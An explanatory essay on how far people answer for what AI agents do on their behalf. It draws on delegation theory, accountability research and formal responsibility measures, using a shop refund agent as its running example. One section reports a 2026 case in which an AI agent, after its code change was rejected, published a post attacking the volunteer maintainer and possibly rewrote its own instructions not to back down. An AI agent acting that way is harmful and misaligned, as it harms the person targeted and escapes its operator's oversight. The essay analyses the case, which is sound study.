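# Human accountability for what AI agents do on a person's behalf

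## What is handed to an AI agent, and what it means to answer for it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions. People and companies use AI agents to write and run software, answer customers, move data between systems and pay bills. An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

An AI agent is a poor candidate to answer for the harm it causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot hold legal duties or owe compensation. Most philosophers also deny that they are moral agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an AI agent has no career or reputation to protect. That leaves people to answer for the harm, but it is hard to decide how much a person answers for when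 the AI agent did most of the task. On one view, the person's responsibility shrinks as the AI agent's share of the work grows. A rival view holds that people remain responsible, but for the terms on which they authorised the AI agent to act.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot returns text. If a shop manager asks one whether a customer deserves a refund, the manager reads the reply and decides whether to pay, so any payment is the manager's own act. An AI agent with access to the payment system makes the payment itself.

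*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents already on the market, looks for systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous user input and break a broad objective such as "make money" into subgoals. An AI agent may also revise its plan as new information arrives, pass work to other systems and keep working while its surroundings change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* concludes that a permission that made sense when the task began may therefore stop making sense halfway through. People who picture AI systems only as chat windows easily miss all this, according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), because delegation looks like control rather than conversation. The paper's examples come from scientific computing, where an AI agent may read diagnostic logs and then change a job's configuration or restart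 a service.

For example, a shop manager lets an AI agent pay refunds of up to $200 without review. Larger requests go to the manager. Within the limit, the agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks the delivery record, compares the claim with the shop's return policy, settles the amount, sends the payment, writes to the customer and files a record. Months earlier, the manager wrote the instructions, connected the agent to the payment system and chose the limit. These choices make up the grant of authority, which is the decision that lets an AI agent act, including its purpose, permissions, limits and duration.

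The shop is the principal here, since the AI agent acts in its name and spends its money, and the manager decides for the shop. A software company may well own and run the AI agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the owner from the principal because they hold different powers. The owner can shut the AI agent down, while the principal can withdraw the agent's authority to act on the principal's behalf.

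### Execution, means and goal

A principal can hand over the execution of a task, the choice of means, or the choice of goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026) built the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* on this division. In one story, a human sets the goal and the means, and the AI system carries them out. In another, the human sets only the goal. In a third, the AI system arrives at both the goal and the means.

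The same steps apply in the shop. "Pay $180 to the card used for this order" hands over only execution. "Settle refund requests under the return policy, up to $200" also hands over the means, because the AI agent decides which records to check, whether to ask for a photograph and how much to pay. "Do whatever keeps our customers loyal" largely hands over the goal, because the AI agent could conclude that refunds nobody requested would keep customers loyal. The manager has actually handed over execution and means but kept the goal.

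In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI system infers that money would increase its influence in society and hacks bank accounts to get it. No human gave it that goal. Leaving a goal open is an act of the principal, so it differs from an AI system taking up a goal that nobody gave it, even if the human chose neither goal nor means in either case.

A person who delegates a task can keep control of the goal more easily than control of the means. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) treats a delegated task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should produce. Delegating an action also means delegating some result of it, and delegating a result always means delegating at least one action, possibly one the delegator does not know about. Delegation is "close" when the delegator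 specifies the whole task and expects only execution, and "open" when the delegator specifies less, perhaps only the result. In open delegation, the agent also has to find a plan and sometimes choose between plans. Delegators cannot always avoid this by writing fuller instructions, because they often lack the local and current knowledge that the task needs, as when a manager does not know what tomorrow's customers will claim.

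Falcone and Castelfranchi also separate a task from the check on whether it succeeded. A delegator can keep the check, give it to whoever does the task, give it to a third party or drop it. For small refunds, the words "without review" rule out only the first option. The instruction doesn't settle whether the agent, a third party or no one should do the check, which is a fairly large omission.

Writers disagree about whether delegating a task also transfers responsibility for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and applies this definition to AI systems as well as humans. Porter and colleagues consider it illegitimate to talk of transferring moral duties or moral responsibility to AI systems, and warn that people could use such talk to avoid their own. The dispute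 is partly verbal, since Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can take on tasks, though not duties. On their account, handling refunds can become the AI agent's job, while the duty to treat customers fairly remains with the shop and its staff.

### Four ways of being responsible

"Responsible" covers several relations, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished and Porter and colleagues adapt to AI. Suppose the AI agent pays $180 to the wrong customer, who shares a surname with the customer who returned a coat.

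Causal responsibility concerns how far a person's conduct made a difference to the outcome. Porter and colleagues use a minimal test, under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. The manager's standing permission to pay, the two similar names and the AI agent's mismatch were together sufficient for the wrong payment. Without the permission, the other two conditions would not have been sufficient, so the manager's grant of it was a cause. The test gives only a yes or no answer, and many other conditions also count as causes under it, including the return of the coat.

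A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Porter and colleagues require that the person caused the outcome, acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen it. The outcome can then be attributed to that person, and others may ask them for their reasons. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect.

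Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished. Its conditions vary by country and branch of law. In common-law countries, many civil claims are for negligence, which requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. But an employer may also have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences.

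In ordinary cases, one of these relations can hold without the others. If the manager tested the AI agent with care, and the wrong payment came from a fault in the bank's records that nobody could have foreseen, the grant was still a cause, but the manager is not to blame. The shop still owes $180 to the customer who returned the coat, and the manager still has to explain the loss to the owner of the business, who may listen and take no further action. A manager who connects the AI agent without testing it deserves blame for carelessness even if, by luck, no payment goes wrong and nobody has a loss to claim for.

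Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A clerk who passes on the AI agent's refusals may take all of the customers' anger despite having no say over the policy or the limit. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes as a person who absorbs responsibility for a system they have little control over.

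### Accountability as a relation

Of the four terms, people use accountability most loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

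Bovens had European institutions in mind, but his definition is general. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and they need only be possible. Bovens considers that possibility essential because it separates being held to account from merely providing information, though some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. He also argues that transparency is not sufficient, because opening records does not oblige any particular forum to examine them.

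Under this definition, the shop's AI agent is not accountable merely because its log can contain a reason for every payment. If a payment goes wrong, the shop can change the agent's instructions or remove it, but the agent does not face a penalty as an employee would. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* describes accountability in such cases as displaced outward, away from the process that selected the action. A person still has to account for the payment, and can use the log to do so.

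That person may have to give it to several forums. Bovens stresses that a forum need not be the actor's principal, since courts and professional associations judge people who do not work for them. So even if the manager is satisfied with the AI agent's explanation, the matter is not closed. The business owner can still ask about the $180, and so can a court if the customer sues.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) draws on Bovens to treat accountability as a matter of who owes an account, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences, rather than as a substance, some of which remains with the human after automation. "For which conduct" is probably the most useful of these questions. The manager can explain why refunds of that size went out unseen, but cannot explain the confusion of surnames as they would a mistake of their own.

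One person's accountability doesn't have to reduce another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum contrasts accountability with liability, where finding someone to pay may release the others involved. Accountability applies to everyone who had a part in the outcome.

### The proportional view and its rival

The proportional view is that a person's responsibility falls as the AI agent's share of the work, *a*, rises from 0 to 1. In its strict form, the person's responsibility is 1 − *a*. In a looser form, responsibility still falls whenever *a* rises, but not necessarily by the same amount. If the AI agent's eight steps and the manager's one grant of authority each count as one unit of work, the strict form leaves the manager with one ninth of the responsibility for the wrong payment.

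The view is appealing. A manager who approved each refund by hand might have noticed the mismatch and stopped the payment. The manager who set a limit in the spring saw nothing and could not intervene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection with some control over events, an ability to know and consider the consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Delegation seems to weaken both control and knowledge. Taken further, this reasoning leads to the worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms that an AI system caused and for which no human seems to meet these conditions. The view also offers some protection to people in the clerk's position.

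It assumes that a person's control and knowledge shrink in proportion to their share of the work, and its supporters have to defend that assumption. A manager who performs none of the steps may still be able to read the log every evening and lower the limit at any time.

The negative part of the rival claim is that responsibility does not fall in proportion to automation. *Executive Judgement* assumes, without claiming to prove, that people and institutions keep the obligations of their roles even after they hand some of the thinking to a machine. Hron (2026), in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, writes of professional work: "Execution shifts to the system. Responsibility still sits with the human." Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers, so his statement is one supplier's view and not independent evidence.

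On this view, responsibility moves to the conditions of authorisation, so the manager answers mainly for the decision to let the AI agent pay and for the terms of that decision. With 300 requests a month, for instance, a limit of $200 per refund still lets the agent pay out up to $60,000 without review, and the manager should be able to explain why there was no monthly cap. In Ferreira's formal version, while a revocable mandate is in force, the principal answers through it for the AI agent's behaviour.

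A similar shift happened in public administration before AI agents existed. Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that when computers took over decisions on student loans and speeding tickets, responsibility moved from the "street-level" officials who had handled individual cases to the managers and computer experts who turned the rules into algorithms.

One can accept either part of the rival claim without the other. Someone might hold that the manager answers for every payment exactly as if the manager had made it by hand, so responsibility has neither fallen nor moved. Someone else might attach most of the responsibility to the grant and still think that blame for any single payment is lighter. The positive part also assumes that whoever signs the grant controls its terms, which is not always true. If the software company set the limit and the manager could only accept it, the company's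 choice needs explaining too.

### What counts as a share of the work

There is no agreed unit for measuring an AI agent's share of the work. If we count steps, the agent does eight ninths of the work on a refund, but a more detailed log of the same refund might list thirty steps and raise the agent's share to 97 per cent.

Measuring the work in hours gives a different answer. Suppose the manager spent three hours on the instructions and the AI agent takes 20 seconds per refund. At 300 refunds a month, the manager has done about 64 per cent of the work after one month and 13 per cent after a year. On the strict proportional view, the manager's responsibility would have dropped by four fifths over that time, although the grant of authority had not changed.

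Counting decisions doesn't show how much each one matters. The AI agent decides thousands of requests, but the manager's one decision settled how all of them would go. Difficulty is no more reliable as a measure, since matching a message to an order is easy and judging whether a customer really received a torn coat is not. Tomašev and colleagues list complexity, duration, criticality and reversibility as separate characteristics of a delegated task, and a high score on one implies little about the others. For example, sending the money is among the simplest steps in the refund, but it is the hardest to undo. Formal measures of a person's share try to avoid these problems by starting from the outcome instead of a count of the work.

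## Measuring a person's share in an outcome

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's causal responsibility by how much the machine's output leaves unsettled about the final decisions. The measure runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if an observer who sees the output can predict every decision, because the person has then added nothing, and 1 if the output does not help predict the decisions, because they then come entirely from the person.

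### What a reviewer adds to a recommendation

The model measures unpredictability as entropy, a quantity from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. In general, if X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once an observer knows Y. When a person sees a machine's recommendation Y and then makes the final decision X, the person's share is

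Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the decision and the recommendation taken together.

In the shop, refund requests for more than $200 go to the manager. Suppose the AI agent recommends paying half of them and refusing the rest, and the manager reverses 5 per cent of each kind of recommendation. The manager still pays half of the requests, so someone who hasn't seen the recommendation has a 50 per cent chance of guessing the decision, and H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who has seen it can guess right 95 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95), or about 0.29 bits, so the manager's share is about 29 per cent. A manager who reads every file but never reverses a recommendation has a share of zero by this measure.

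The manager's share rises quickly at first. Reversing 1 per cent of the recommendations gives the manager a share of about 8 per cent, and reversing 10 per cent gives 47 per cent. The share also depends on the mix of cases. If the agent recommends payment for 95 per cent of requests and the manager still reverses 5 per cent of each kind of recommendation, the manager's share is about 63 per cent, because the decisions are easier to predict overall and the reversals account for more of the remaining uncertainty. The agent does the same work on each request in all these cases, so the changes in the manager's share do not reflect any change in the division of labour.

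The agent pays refunds of up to $200 without asking, and the manager's share in the outcome is zero. The manager chose the limit, but a limit that never changes has an entropy of 0. ResQu treats it as part of the system's design, so it affects the calculation without adding to the manager's share.

### Accuracy and preferences

Douer and Meyer's worked example is an autonomous weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or a lookalike. A human operator then decides whether to engage, making the best possible use of some independent information and knowledge of the weapon's accuracy. Accuracy here means detection sensitivity, the distance between the average readings for targets and lookalikes, measured in standard deviations.

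The operator always makes the final decision, but the operator's share in the outcome ranges from almost nothing to almost everything. It falls below 20 per cent when the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to zero when the weapon is more than three times as sensitive. When the weapon is less than a third as sensitive as the operator, the operator accounts for nearly all of the outcome. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent if both have high sensitivity and 60 to 80 per cent if both have low sensitivity, because a weapon with low sensitivity adds little to the operator's own judgement.

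These results give the proportional view some support. Douer and Meyer prove that, under their assumptions, the human share falls steadily as the machine becomes more sensitive. But the machine's sensitivity is different from its share of the work, which stays the same throughout the example. A more skilled operator would also have a larger share in the outcome without taking over any of the machine's tasks.

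A difference in preferences can outweigh the machine's greater accuracy. If the weapon's designers care much more about missed targets than the operator does, the weapon will recommend attacks that the operator considers too risky, and the operator has reason to rely on it less. When the weapon is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is under 10 per cent if the two use similar thresholds, but 40 to 50 per cent if their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. Something similar would happen in the shop if the software company had tuned the agent to please customers and the manager wanted to save money.

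The score is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it. Douer and Meyer model both arrangements the same way because they leave out time and the operator can impose the same decision in either case. In practice, a manager who has ten seconds to stop a payment is in a worse position than one who has to approve it before it goes through.

### Predicted, measured and felt shares

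People may not use a machine's advice as well as the model assumes. Douer and Meyer (2019) tested this in two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In the first, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory, deciding whether rectangles on a screen represented intact or defective items. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped, so the students could not be sure. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified each item. Forty per cent of the items were defective. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

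Half the students had a hard version of the task, with a sensitivity of 1, and half had an easier version, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student completed 100 trials with each of two systems. The better system, with a sensitivity of 2.3, caught 87 per cent of defective items and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of intact ones. The weaker system, with a sensitivity of 1, caught 69 per cent and wrongly flagged 31 per cent.

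In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two systems that both had a sensitivity of 2.3. One system weighted the two kinds of error as the students' payoffs did. The other put far more weight on missed defects, so it caught 99.6 per cent of defects but also flagged 65 per cent of intact items.

The predicted share is the ResQu score of a student who uses the system perfectly. Douer and Meyer calculated the measured share from the students' actual choices. The felt share is an average of three ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

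| Student's sensitivity | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Better, same preferences | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Better, different preferences | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six averages, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and measured shares and 0.943 between measured and felt shares. Six averages is a small sample, and highly correlated numbers can still differ greatly in size. For students with poor sensitivity and a good system, the model predicted a share of 12 per cent, but the measured share was 46 per cent. The second experiment reproduced this gap.

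Those students would have scored better by copying the system's output every time. Because they overestimated their own ability, much of what they added was error. Under ResQu, a harmful reversal adds as much to a person's share as a useful one. In the refund case, a manager who reversed one recommendation in twenty at random would also have a share of 29 per cent.

The felt share is closer to a sense of contribution than of responsibility. Students reported it by answering three questions about whether they had used the system, had relied on it more than on themselves and could have done as well without it. Their answers depended more on how good the system seemed than on their measured share.

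Participants also rated whether a person helped by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, the average answer was 5.9 for the weaker system. For the better system, it was 5.0 among students with the easier task and 4.3 among those with the harder one. The students thought a person was less responsible when the system was better, but their average answer stayed slightly above the midpoint of the scale even where the predicted share was only 12 per cent. Most participants were engineering undergraduates who learned at once whether each decision was right, whereas a shop manager may not hear about a wrong refund for weeks.

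### A zero score in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied ResQu to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor on one of the 30 tanks fails and reports that the tank is empty when it still holds milk. An alert is therefore correct 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators estimated that they would be right 90 per cent of the time if they judged from memory whether a tank was empty.

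Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and leaving the control room to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750. Even when the operator doubts an alert, the tank is empty 99.8 per cent of the time, so the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing. The best policy is to flush after every alert, so the alert alone determines the decision and the operator's share in the outcome is zero.

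Douer and colleagues then asked five employees how responsible an operator was in a story about a false alert. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled a tank half an hour earlier and was away from the control room when the alert came. The operator flushed the tank and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. Among the employees, a control-room operator thought the operator had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the chief financial officer and the quality manager gave similar ratings. Douer and colleagues compare this to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. They also call the ratings anecdotal, which is appropriate with only five respondents.

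Another of their stories supports this interpretation. The operator suspects a false alert and checks the tank, but it really is empty and the check delays production. Three of the five employees still held him responsible for the delay. Some of them may simply have blamed him for whatever loss occurred.

But the shift supervisor said the operator could have called him. The calculation doesn't include that option, because Douer and colleagues let their ideal operator only flush the tank or go and look. Calling about every alert would hardly be worthwhile, since complying with false alerts costs only about 1.26 shekels per alert on average. Calling about a tank that someone had just filled is more reasonable, because a full tank lasts about four hours. The operator's share is zero only given the options and information in the model, and the managers were judging him partly on an option outside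 it.

### Whether the outcome depended on the person

ResQu describes a pattern of decisions, while Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, score a single act in a single event. They begin with a yes-or-no definition of causation, as Porter and colleagues do, and add a measure of how close the act came to being decisive. The act's degree of responsibility is 0 if it was not a cause and 1/(k + 1) if it was, where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone.

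If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote on the winning side is already decisive, and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

The agent could not have sent the $180 to the wrong customer without the manager's permission, so k is 0 and the permission scores 1. It would still score 1 if the agent had taken thirty steps instead of eight. The agent's confusion of the two surnames also scores 1, because without it the money would have gone to the right customer. The scores need not sum to 1, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that the manager was the only one responsible. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a bottle breaks only if two rocks hit it, and both throwers score 1.

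A person's score falls when something else would have produced the same result. Suppose the shop's owner had separately given the agent the same permission, and either permission was enough. Removing the owner's permission would make the manager's decisive, and because that is one change, the manager's score drops to 1/2. With ten such permissions, each person who gave one would score 1/10. A company could lower everyone's score by collecting approvals it did not need, even though each manager would have done the same thing as before. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for this score.

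A separate measure, the "degree of blame", depends on what the person knew before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

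Suppose the shop manager believed there was a 2 per cent chance that the agent would confuse two customers, but a proper test would have shown a 30 per cent chance. The manager's degree of blame for such a mistake is 0.02 using the first figure and 0.30 using the second. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect, and they accept that a court may care about what the doctor should have known. The formula works with either figure, but choosing between them means deciding whether the manager had a duty to test the agent, which the formula cannot determine.

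Chockler and Halpern's definitions also leave out the person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgement. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews the two measures alongside a refined definition of causation that accounts for how normal an event is, since normality affects what people call a cause. Under that definition, the mix-up of surnames would probably stand out as a cause more than a permission that had worked without trouble for months.

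### Dividing the outcome into shares

Chockler and Halpern give the same score to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to a winning voter in a 100–99 election, even though the second voter shares the result with 99 others. They suggest that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties who produced it, might distinguish the two cases. It is calculated by adding the parties one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the party whose arrival first makes the result possible gets full credit. A party's Shapley value is its average credit across all the orders, and the values sum to 1.

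In the wrong refund, the parties are the manager, who grants permission, and the AI agent, which makes the payment. Both are necessary, so whichever comes second completes the outcome. Each comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets one half. If the software company's connection to the payment system is also necessary, there are six orders and each party comes last in two of them, so each gets one third. With n necessary parties, each gets 1/n. The hours a party worked and the number of steps it took don't affect its share.

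The result depends on what counts as a party. If each of the agent's eight steps is a separate party, the manager's share becomes one ninth, the same as under the strict proportional view. Treating the agent as one party is more reasonable here, because the manager authorised it as a whole and its steps run as a single process. The choice is harder when several AI agents from different suppliers divide the work, and someone has to decide how to count them before calculating the shares.

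More automation can increase the human share. If the manager authorises two AI agents, and either could make the payment without the other, the manager's permission is still necessary but neither agent is individually necessary. The three can join in six possible orders, and the manager completes the outcome in the four where at least one agent has already joined. The manager's Shapley value is therefore two thirds, and each agent's is one sixth.

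When a refund within the $200 limit is described in the simplest way, the manager's share is 0 under ResQu, 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, and one half under the Shapley value. The figures differ because ResQu treats the permission as fixed and measures variation that comes from the manager, while Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on what would have happened without the permission. The Shapley value also depends on that, but it divides a fixed total among the parties. None of the three gives the manager a share that shrinks steadily as the agent does more work, unless someone first counts each piece of work as a separate party.

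### What the scores leave out

To calculate a ResQu score, an analyst needs to know how often each recommendation and each decision occurs, and these frequencies have to be stable. That assumption is reasonable for a milk sensor but less so for an AI agent that does a different task each day or whose supplier updates its model every few months. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score over time to see whether it settles, and testing how much it changes under different assumptions.

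An average is also of little use in judging one bad payment. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction. Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't require frequencies, but it does require agreement on what would have happened if the manager had acted differently. People may reasonably disagree about that when an AI agent can reach the same result by several routes.

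All three measures concern causal responsibility and leave out a person's duties. The Shapley values sum to 1, so they look like the percentages of fault a jury might set, but the calculation contains no standard of care. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from "role responsibility", the duties for which an operator answers to others. They warn that an operator with a demanding role and almost no influence may face unjustified liability. This mismatch is a good reason to reconsider the operator's role, but it doesn't show whether the operator carried it out properly.

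Suppose two managers approve every recommendation they receive. One checks the order and delivery record each time and finds nothing wrong. The other clicks "approve" without reading. Both have a ResQu score of zero. If the second manager approves a refund to the wrong customer, the score is still zero, even though the two surnames were plainly visible on the screen and the manager was responsible for reviewing the payment and could have stopped it. Whether a manager should have intervened, and how serious the failure is morally, depend on what the job required and what the manager could have noticed.

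## Whether a smaller part in the work means less moral responsibility

Blame normally requires control and foresight, and delegation can weaken both. This is a moral argument for the view that responsibility is proportional to a person's part in the work, and it doesn't depend on counting steps or calculating causal shares.

### Control and foresight

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people hold its designer or operator responsible because they controlled how it worked. Matthias argued that this does not work for machines that learn from experience, because their makers and owners can no longer predict what they will do. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, quote his definition of the gap as a class of machine actions over which "nobody has enough control" to assume responsibility.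 Matthias thought society could either give up such machines or accept that nobody would answer for some of the harm they caused.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He argued that the manufacturer, the programmer and the commanding officer could not have predicted or controlled the attack, and that punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for war crimes, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons. Oimann and Tollon explain that the weapon he describes is competent enough for the people behind it to be excused, but not competent enough to be responsible itself.

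*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. Users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent's behaviour, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But blame doesn't require complete control. A dog owner can't control everything a dog does and may still be to blame for letting it off the lead near a playground. Matthias more carefully writes of "enough control", though the phrase doesn't specify how much is enough.

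The argument also supports the proportional view less than it seems to. A bank's standing order does all the work of paying the rent each month, yet the account holder's control and foresight are intact because they know exactly what it will do and can cancel it. A refund agent that handled only one step, but in a way nobody could predict, would weaken both more.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

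A case from February 2026 tests the argument better than refunds do, because the AI agent's operator says they never asked for what it did. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the code run faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded that week.

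Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers rejected the agent's code because Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and because they had set this task aside for beginners. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

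The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run AI agents with access to files, accounts and the web. Its operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. They gave the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. They also told it to schedule its own checks for replies and to "blog frequently", so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

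The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported the complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional". They kept it running and, according to Shambaugh, never explained why.

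A text file set out the agent's personality. In the version the operator shared, the agent is a "scientific programming God" that should not let humans "bully or intimidate" it. The file forbids obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, and adds "Everything else is fair game". But OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator doesn't know when an instruction in it not to stand down first appeared.

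All of this comes from an anonymous person with a motive to play down their part. The independent evidence is mainly the agent's activity on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Shambaugh found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. He estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI agent. These are the victim's estimates, but he also points out that the research and writing happened too quickly for a person to have done them by hand.

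If the operator did order the attack, they are to blame much as if they had written the post, even if the order was one typed sentence and the agent did the research, writing and publishing. The division of work would be almost the same as in the operator's version of events, but the operator's responsibility would be very different.

### No fixed amount of blame

*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) rejects the strict form of the proportional view, which treats responsibility as a fixed total, so that whatever the AI agent takes on reduces the person's share. How responsible someone is for an outcome depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. An employee who ignored a warning is no less negligent if a second employee turns out to have ignored it too.

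This reply refutes the formula 1 − *a* but not Matthias's argument, because the operator's control and foresight could be low regardless of what the agent contributed. The reply also implies that if it makes no sense to blame the AI agent, the agent's supposed share of blame does not pass to the operator, whose blame still depends on what the operator did and could have known.

### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

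A drunk driver may have no real control over the car at the moment of a crash. People still blame the driver, who could have chosen not to drink or to leave the car at home. Philosophers call this tracing. It justifies blaming a person for something they could not control if it resulted from an earlier choice they could control, and they could have foreseen where that choice might lead.

Danaher (2022) writes in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that many replies to Matthias rely on some version of tracing. People who run AI agents do seem to make earlier choices to which responsibility could be traced. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by OpenClaw users and found that they decided at installation, not during a task, which files, credentials and networks the agent could reach. MJ Rathbun's operator likewise let the agent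 publish without approval well before it wrote about Shambaugh.

Foresight is harder to establish. Tracing requires only that the harm was of a foreseeable kind, so it doesn't matter that the operator could not have predicted a post about Shambaugh in particular, just as it doesn't matter that a drunk driver cannot predict which pedestrian the car will hit. But whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly its kind is described, which can range from "something embarrassing happens online", which makes almost any harm foreseeable, to "1,100 words about one maintainer's prejudice", which makes almost none foreseeable. A sensible test is whether the person could have seen enough to take a particular precaution. An agent that blogs often, answers critics unaided and has instructions not to back down could well publish something nasty about a critic, and that was reason enough to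 hold back any post naming a real person until the operator had read it.

This inference is weaker if the operator did not write the instructions. Shambaugh suggests that the operator may have written a combative personality file, in which case the attack was a predictable result of negligence, or that the agent may have rewritten the file bit by bit. In the second case, the operator would be at fault for letting the agent change its own instructions without checking them, which is less serious. Even so, the file included an open invitation for the agent to update it, so the operator had some warning.

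Tracing fails if the person could not have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose the shop's refund agent, while checking a delivery record, finds an unknown flaw in the courier's computers and brings down the courier's whole network. Nothing about a return policy or a $200 limit would lead a shop manager to expect that. The manager is not to blame for the harm, even though the manager's permission was one of its causes.

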